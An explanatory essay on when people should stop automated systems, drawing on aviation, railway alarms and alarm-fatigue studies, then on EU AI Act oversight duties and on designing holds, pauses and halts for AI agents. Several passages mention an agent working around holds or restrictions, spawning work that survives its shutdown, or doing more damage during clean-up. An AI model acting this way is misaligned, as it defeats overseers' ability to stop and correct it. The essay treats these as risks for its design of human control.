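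New York's subway rule is about as strict as the pilots' list, but it can only change the decisions of passengers who know it, and most have never studied it.

The evidence on lists of reasons to reject a takeoff comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons or anecdotes. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing airlines that switch to the shorter list at 80 knots with those that switch at 100. They could look at how often each group rejects takeoffs between those speeds and what happened to the crews who continued. According to ICAO's figures, pilots begin 18% of rejected takeoffs in that range.

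Designers of automatic alarms must choose a numerical threshold. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they usually set it very low so that the system misses few dangers, which makes most of the alarms false. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, argue that designers' only guidance on the right threshold is an assumption that users mind false alarms and missed dangers equally. That assumption implies a threshold of 50%, which is far too high for a danger that can kill.

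### Practising the decision and practising the stop

Training people to recognise danger can reduce unneeded stops, while practising the stop itself mostly makes each stop safer, whether or not it was needed. In the study of 97 runway overruns, continuing the takeoff would have avoided 52% of them and better stopping technique would have avoided 15%, so pilots had more to gain from getting better at recognising danger.

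In Boeing's simulator experiments, according to van Es, crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called the stop and carried it out. Boeing recommended that captains do both, and many airlines adopted this. Only six trials tested a first officer doing both, with an experienced Boeing captain playing the part, but Boeing became more confident after repeating the test with real airline crews. The experiments did not test whether crews stop too readily.

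The before-and-after evidence from accidents is weaker. Crews had decided before V1 but acted after V1 in 17% of late stops that ended in an accident or serious incident before the 1993 training package, and in 11% after it (roughly 11 of 63 cases and 8 of 72). The drop could easily be due to chance.

Based on the percentages of wrong stops, engine trouble led to about 16 in the first period and about ten in the second, while the number for wheel and tyre trouble rose from about five to about eight. This would fit pilots getting better at recognising the fault they practised and not the others. But engines also became more reliable, the numbers are small, and van Es found no good explanation for the change.

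*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a controlled study, comes close to testing training. Participants looked for mines in sonar images, both unaided and with software that flagged possible mines at a lower or higher false-alarm rate. The researchers told only one of two groups about the change in the rate. The rate had a significant effect when participants didn't know about it. The groups differed in what they knew about the software, not in how much they had practised, so the study supports telling people how often alarms are wrong more than it supports drills.

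A direct test would randomly assign pilots to practise either engine failures alone or a mixture of faults. Both groups would then face new faults, some requiring a stop. Scoring the decisions to continue as well as the stops would show whether the training had improved the pilots' judgement or only made them more hesitant.

### Fines, delays, counts and blame

A penalty for unneeded stops also discourages needed ones, because people have to decide before they know which kind theirs is. Let F be the penalty a person expects, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If it applies only to unneeded stops, the person's threshold rises from C/(C + B) to

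(C + F) / (C + F + B)

and if it applies to every stop, the threshold becomes

(C + F) / (C + B).

Suppose C is 1 and B is 99, so that the best threshold is 1%. A penalty of 9 for unneeded stops raises the threshold to 9.2%, and the same penalty for all stops raises it to 10%. Exempting needed stops from the penalty therefore makes little difference. Exempting honest mistakes helps much more, because it returns the threshold to 1% for anyone acting in good faith.

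Fines can target deliberate misuse only if the railway can tell it from a mistake, and all the evidence on their effect is anecdotal. RailStaff reports 89 alarm activations on Greater Anglia trains between 1 April and 4 September 2021. The company classed most as malicious, but 13%, or about 12, came from passengers who wanted help. A fine might deter malicious use, but passengers who want help need an easier way to reach staff. Catching a few people could also reduce misuse more than trying to deter everyone. amNewYork's *MTA chief says most subway emergency brake pulls are caused by vandals* describes a man arrested in 2019 over brake pulls on numerous trains.

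Delays discourage unneeded stops only if the person who makes the stop minds the delay. Greater Anglia's alarms caused nearly 12 minutes of delay each, but other passengers bore most of that, and a vandal can get off the train. A Claude Code user who interrupts needlessly, by contrast, loses their own time.

One of the four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) provides some evidence on how people weigh delays. Eighty students did sums while an alarm system flagged faulty containers in a simulated chemical plant. They earned 1.5 points per sum, gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, and the points affected their pay. They could check an alarm against the true reading, but this took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do sums.

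In one group, only 10% of alarms were true. Ignoring an alarm there earned an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points, so a check that guaranteed two points gained only 0.4. Students in a version without checks had completed a sum about every ten seconds, which suggests that each check took time worth a little over one point. The students still checked nearly every alarm. They apparently cared more about avoiding a missed fault than the points justified, so an employer can't assume that pay alone will set the threshold.

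The evidence on performance counts is mostly anecdotal, and neither the nuclear industry nor the NRC's pilot showed whether counting scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) makes operators hesitate. The evidence for protection from blame is similarly weak, and consists mainly of consultants' accounts of why Toyota's workers pull the cord to stop the line and Ford's did not. Of the four incentives, protection from blame is still the most promising for honest mistakes, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance whether a stop is needed.

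### What false alarms do to the people who respond

On South Western Railway, a guard has to walk through the stationary train after each passenger alarm while other trains wait behind it, according to Hello Rayo's *Passengers 'pulling the cord' delay trains* (2022). A guard who has answered many unneeded alarms may take the next one less seriously, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most experiments on this effect use machine alarms, so they apply only indirectly to alarms that people raise.

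The psychologist Breznitz threatened participants with an electric shock and gave them three warnings over three minutes. They could protect themselves at any point before the shock, and most of those who did so acted straight after the first warning. If people generally decide this early, those who doubt the warnings because of earlier false alarms could decide not to act before a later warning can change their minds.

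Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the others responded to all or none. Matching is a poor compromise because, when 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 75% of them is right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for answering them all. When only 25% are true, someone who matches ignores three quarters of the real dangers. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on this research, found that alarm urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly.

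The effect didn't appear in real air traffic control. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on 497 alerts at five centres, reached the same conclusion. The main study had about 270 true alerts, or some 54 per centre, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

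Air traffic controllers can check an alarm against the radar, but most of the students in earlier experiments had no way to check. Manzey and colleagues tested how much being able to check matters. In their first experiment, 56 students could not check alarms. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. In the second experiment, students could check, and nobody in the two groups with the fewest true alarms ignored more than 90%. Making the check take about 14 seconds in a third experiment changed little, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Extra work did affect the result in a fourth experiment. These results fit the air traffic findings well, though controllers are also trained professionals with far more at stake than students.

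A false first alert can make drivers delay the next emergency vehicle considerably longer, but a true alert largely reverses the effect. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator study in which 80 drivers received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next ambulance or police car by an average of 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for those whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when each group had experienced one true and one false alert, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, and the order no longer made a clear difference.

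Studies can also disagree because they compare alarms with different things. Song and Wolfe (2026) note in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that false alarms repeatedly reduced compliance in earlier experiments, yet drivers in some simulators braked sooner with warnings that were false over 20% of the time than with no warning at all. Both findings can be true because an unreliable alarm may be worse than a reliable one but still better than no alarm.

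The definition of a false alarm also varies. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American en-route centres were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. If that method is more likely to count unanswered alerts as nuisances, it could misclassify true alerts that controllers ignored, and so hide a cry-wolf effect. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in West African airspace to be false. Wickens and colleagues' reassuring result came from centres where about half the alerts were true, so it may not hold in West African airspace.

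Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a warning even when they believe it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) lists reasons residents gave for not evacuating, including travel costs, dangerous roads and fear of looting. Fewer false warnings would not remove these reasons.

The cry-wolf effect is a bigger risk for graded stops than for direct ones. When a passenger pulls the emergency cord on a subway, the train brakes even if the driver doubts the alarm, though the crew may rush their inspection afterwards. On a European train between stations, a driver who doubts the alarm can acknowledge it and keep going. Graded stops therefore need a quick way to check alarms, such as a camera or an intercom, and someone with time to use it. Responders who have neither may start disabling the alarms, as some building staff and machine operators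 seem to have done.

### Whether fewer unneeded stops means better control

Managers naturally treat a fall in unneeded stops as an improvement, although people may only have become more reluctant to stop. Signal detection theory separates better judgement from reluctance with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which describes how well a person tells danger from safety:

d′ = z(share of dangers stopped) − z(share of safe cases stopped)

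Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose people stop the system in 80% of dangerous cases and 40% of safe ones, and the rate in safe cases then falls to 20%.

| | Dangers stopped | Safe cases stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| After, if people are more reluctant | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After, if people judge better | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

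The "safe cases stopped" column is the same whether people catch 60% of the dangers or 80%, so only data on missed stops can show which is true.

When 10% of alarms were true in experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students left most false alarms alone whether or not they could check them, but those who could check caught far more real faults. Students who couldn't check answered about 16% of alarms in the second half of the experiment. They couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, so they presumably caught about 16% of the real faults. Students who could check made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Even if all their errors were misses, they caught about 80% of the faults behind those alarms.

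The air traffic study shows why cases in which nobody acted also need to be sorted into true and false alerts. The higher number of unanswered alerts at some centres seemed to show that controllers had started ignoring them. Wickens and colleagues could test this only because they worked out which of those alerts were true.

The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the people at the controls. Equipment may have become more reliable, a vandal who caused many of the stops may have moved away, or an airline may have shortened its list of reasons to stop. Even a full record of missed stops would allow a fair comparison only if it covered similar dangers before and after the change.

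Real dangers are often too rare to show whether a change affected the share of them that people catch. Distinguishing an 80% catch rate from a 60% one takes roughly 50 known dangers before the change and 50 after it, and the New York subway recorded only 30 real emergencies among its brake pulls in a year. Pilots and reactor operators can face that many simulated faults within months. Passengers don't have simulator sessions, so a railway would have to search its camera footage and injury reports for emergencies in which nobody pulled the brake.

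## Setting override conditions for AI systems

Most companies that use AI systems can currently decide when people should stop those systems. From December 2027, European law will require some systems to have a stop control, but companies will still set most of the conditions for using it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and safety components in some medical devices. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them:

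- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A recruiter using hiring software can override a single rejection, but needs the stop button if the software is rejecting every applicant over 50. The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier or more autonomous system needs stronger controls.

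The article doesn't cover when people should press the button, how quickly it must work, what counts as a safe state or who may restart the system.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two main dates.

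| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; the Commission must add matching rules to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028 |

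The exemption for older systems is wide. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting Article 14.

Classification depends largely on a system's purpose, so the article probably wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent, no matter how often its users need to stop it.

### No limit on unneeded stops

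Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on unneeded stops or overrides. The only human error it mentions is relying too much on the system, so it has no warning about overriding a system that is right.

One rule in the EU AI Act probably increases unneeded overrides. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Suppose each checker independently rejects 5% of correct matches and accepts 10% of false ones. Requiring both to confirm raises the share of correct matches rejected from 5% to nearly 10%, and lowers the share of false matches accepted from 10% to 1%. The extra rejections are worth accepting if a false match could lead to an innocent person being jailed.

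European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, lists the draft as published on 7 August 2026 and open for comment until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The short abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes requirements and guidance for any sector. It mentions no limit on unneeded stops, though the full draft may set one.

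CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible, decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if this consultation went well. The drafters would then address any comments in the next version. If this standard skips the vote, requests made this autumn for a measure of unneeded stops will have to wait for that version.

A fixed cap on unneeded stops would be a mistake because it would make people more likely to miss necessary ones. Requiring companies to measure both unneeded and missed stops would be more useful.

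### Pausing a system without shutting it down

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes emergency stops from interventions. An intervention changes what an automated system does for a limited time or in a single case, while the system stays active in the background, ready to resume. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while small children walk past.

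Herrmann argues that people avoid the emergency stop because restarting can be slow and awkward, so they let a doubtful process run or find a way around it. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway slip roads, where cars merging in front of them can trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends automatic braking and restores it after a set time.

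The argument fits the formula for the best stop threshold, which rises with the resumption cost, but the argument is untested. Herrmann says nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and that laboratory studies are difficult because the exceptional situations in which people intervene are hard to reproduce.

The timer is also a poor model for stopping an AI agent. Switching automatic braking back on restores a protection, but if someone pauses an agent because it seems to be stealing data, resuming it after ten minutes restores the danger. Herrmann would also let a system end an intervention that might lead to a dangerous situation. That could help a tired driver, but it lets the machine judge whether the person was right to step in, which is the problem behind the off-switch game.

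### Who may stop the system, and on what evidence

If an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, anyone who works with payments should be able to hold a single payment, because a hold does little harm and a junior clerk may be the first to spot a wrong account number. Halting the whole agent delays every payment, so the company might reserve that for trained staff. If so, one of them has to be on duty whenever the agent is running, and the clerk needs a quick way to reach them.

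Reviewers can rarely put a number on the chance that an action is harmful, but they can usually tell whether it can be undone. The stop conditions should therefore depend mainly on the action's consequences. A change to a supplier's bank details justifies a hold on slight suspicion, because fraudsters often request such changes and the money is hard to recover. A misspelt reference doesn't justify a hold, because someone can correct it later. As with pilots, a short list of reasons to stop needs a catch-all, such as "any payment you can't explain".

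The list of override conditions should include attempts to get around a restriction, even when the agent gives a plausible reason. The reviewer can check the reason while the agent is halted.

### What halts, and what it leaves behind

"Stop" can mean several things when software is running:

| Control | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | One proposed action | The agent's other work |
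| Pause | All new actions | Commands the agent has already started |
| Controlled halt | The agent, once it has finished or reversed the current step | That step, until it is complete |
| Immediate halt | The agent, everything it started and its access to other systems | Effects outside the company's control, such as sent emails |

Ending an agent's program may not stop all of its work, because the agent may have scheduled a job for later, started a script on another machine or passed part of the task to a second agent. A control meant to stop everything has to find and end these too, and cancel the passwords and keys they use.

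Halting an AI agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent is updating 500 servers and someone halts it after 200, the company may be left with two incompatible versions. If an agent turns off a firewall to install a patch and someone halts it before it can turn the firewall back on, the network is more exposed than if nobody had intervened.

The chance of harm that justifies a stop therefore changes during a task, as it does during a takeoff. Suppose a harmful update would take 100 hours of work to put right. Stopping before it starts loses one minute, so a stop is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 6,000. Stopping halfway requires ten hours of repairs, which raises the threshold to 1 in 10. The agent should show people when it is about to begin a step that would need a lot of repair work if interrupted, so that they can raise doubts beforehand.

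Engineers can limit the harm done when a stop comes late. Many databases group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and an agent can save a copy of its files before each risky step. If someone halts the agent, a separate program can restore that copy. This clean-up shouldn't depend on the agent, because an agent that has gone wrong might use the time to do more damage.

### When a graded stop is safe

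A graded stop that calls for help while the system keeps running is safe only if

time to notice + time for someone to respond + time to stop < time until serious harm

If people take 20 seconds to notice a problem, a minute to respond and five seconds to stop the agent, they need at least 85 seconds. That is fast enough to stop a batch of payments that the bank sends at the end of the day, but far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

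For most irreversible actions, the safest graded stop is to hold the action first and then call someone. An agent can wait before it deletes a database, and the person's response time adds no danger while it waits. Trains and assembly lines mostly lack this option. A moving train uses up track while its driver takes ten seconds to decide whether to brake, and a car on Toyota's line keeps moving after a worker pulls the andon cord.

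Holding the next action fails when waiting is dangerous. A self-driving car can't hold its next steering movement on a motorway, and an agent that balances a power grid may have only seconds to act. Doing nothing is rarely safe for these systems, so they need a safe fallback, such as pulling over or handing control to simpler software. Article 14's requirement for a safe state matters most for them.

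An immediate halt is the right choice when serious harm has already begun and is spreading, when the agent is working around a hold, or when monitoring has failed and nobody can see what the agent is doing. These situations justify leaving some work half-finished, but a doubtful line in a draft report does not.

### Restarting, and what happens when nobody answers

Staff will hesitate to stop a system if restarting it requires a director's signature. But if anyone can restart it immediately, they may do so before finding out what went wrong. OpenAI did this in July, when it resumed its cyber evaluations about a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

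The rules for restarting should therefore depend on the kind of stop. One reviewer should be able to release a hold in one step. After an immediate halt, a second person should confirm that someone has found the cause, or at least contained it. The agent should never decide to restart.

A held action can also go out of date. If a reviewer approves a payment after four hours, the supplier may have cancelled the invoice by then, so the agent should recheck the facts before it pays.

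Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer a request for approval. Letting the action go ahead after a time limit means nobody has reviewed it, while cancelling it causes unneeded stops whenever reviewers are away. Cancelling is better for actions that can't be undone, but low-risk actions can go ahead and be checked later. If going ahead and cancelling could both cause serious harm, the request should go to a second person before the time limit runs out.

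Herrmann adds that everyone affected must be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control. Otherwise one employee may hold a payment while a colleague, assuming the agent has failed, pays the supplier by hand. When the first employee releases the hold, the company pays twice.

### A hundred unneeded stops a day

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. If reviewers stop 1% of the harmless actions, they make about 100 unneeded stops a day. Suppose they also catch 90% of harmful actions, each of which would take 100 hours to fix.

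| | Whole agent halted | One action held |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost per stop | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time lost to unneeded stops per day | 50 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Average net gain per day | About 40 hours | About 88 hours |
| Best stop threshold | 1 in 200 | 1 in 6,000 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both columns, and fewer than one stop in 100 is needed in either. But with full halts, their work is worthwhile only if a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about 56 hours, while with holds the threshold is just under two hours.

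The last row means that a company that switches from halts to holds should expect more stops. Under full halts, an action has to look about 50 times as risky as usual before stopping is worthwhile, compared with less than twice as risky under holds. A higher activation rate after the switch would therefore be a sensible response to a less disruptive control, though a manager might mistake it for reviewers becoming jumpy.

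The one-minute figure applies only when a reviewer is free to answer. If 100 holds are spread over an eight-hour day, one arrives about every five minutes. A reviewer who leaves for half an hour therefore returns to about six, the oldest of which has lasted as long as a full halt.

Reading 10,000 actions at five seconds each also takes nearly 14 hours, almost a full working day for two people. Software could pass only the 500 riskiest actions to reviewers, which would cut the reading to 42 minutes. If the harmful action is among the 500 on 95% of days, the reviewers would catch 85.5% of harmful actions instead of 90%, and would miss one about every seven days instead of every ten. The extra misses would waste 4.5 hours a day on average, well below the 13 hours of reading saved. If each missed harmful action wasted 1,000 hours, the extra misses would waste 45 hours a day, and it would be better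 for reviewers to read every action.

### Records that would reveal the rate

A company would need several kinds of record to find out how often its own staff stop an agent unnecessarily, and how often they fail to stop it:

| Record | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every stop, with its time, type and reason | The activation rate | Leaves out missed stops |
| Later review of stops | Which were justified, and roughly which were needed | Hindsight |
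| Counterfactual replay | What the agent would have done next | Can't reproduce how outsiders would have reacted |
| Drills with planted faults | The share of dangers people catch, and how fast | People may be more alert if they expect a drill |
| Harm traced back to the action that caused it | Missed stops | Leaves out misses that did no visible harm |

Two more draft standards listed by iTeh Standards could help with the first row. *prEN 18229-1* deals with logging by AI systems. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, listed for publication in June 2027, includes a common model for recording events. A log can show that someone halted the agent at 14:02, but that person has to supply the reason. Herrmann recommends that employees leave a comment explaining why they intervened.

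Reviewers should judge whether a stop was justified before they learn the outcome, using only what the person could see at the time. They can then judge whether the stop was needed by replaying the agent's run from that point, if the company saved the agent's files, instructions and pending actions at the moment of the stop. Herrmann describes a plant operator who runs a similar test on real equipment by keeping a spare pump ready and ignoring a warning to see whether the pump in use fails.

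Missed stops are the hardest errors to find. In the example, reviewers allow about 99,000 actions every ten days, and one of them is harmful. An auditor who checked 100 allowed actions a day at random would find a harmful one about every 990 days. Drills with planted faults are a much faster way to estimate how often staff catch problems, but the planted faults have to resemble real ones. If staff catch 45 of 50, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%.

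A company can also use these records to reduce unneeded stops without making people more reluctant to stop the system. Herrmann suggests that when people keep intervening for the same reason, the company should change the system. If 40 of the 100 daily stops involve the same harmless command, the company can let that command run without review or teach the agent to explain it.

### If records put people off stopping

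The nuclear industry's complaint about scram counts also applies to AI systems, because people may hesitate to stop a system if they know a reviewer will examine each stop.

Paperwork accounts for part of this effect. In the example, holding an action takes one minute. If the reviewer also has to fill in a five-minute form, each hold takes six minutes and the threshold rises from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 1,000. Choosing a reason from a short list instead takes a few seconds, and the company can ask for details later about a sample of stops.

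Fear of blame needs a different remedy, which is usually to separate review from blame. The people who examine stops should have no say over pay or promotion, managers should see totals rather than names, and nobody should face discipline for a stop made in good faith. Deliberate misuse can go through a separate process. Herrmann makes the related point that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions.

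The separation is unlikely to be complete. A court may demand the log after an accident, and in a team of three everyone knows who halted the agent. Removing names would also hide useful differences between people, such as the gap between the few judges who improved on an algorithm and the many who didn't. A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes and let only the review team match codes to people, for example to offer someone training.

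Staff may not believe these promises, so the company should test whether the records deter them from stopping the system. It could randomly assign some teams to full records and others to a bare log of stops, then plant the same faults for all of them. If the teams with full records catch fewer faults or take longer to act, the company should simplify the records, even if those teams make fewer unneeded stops.
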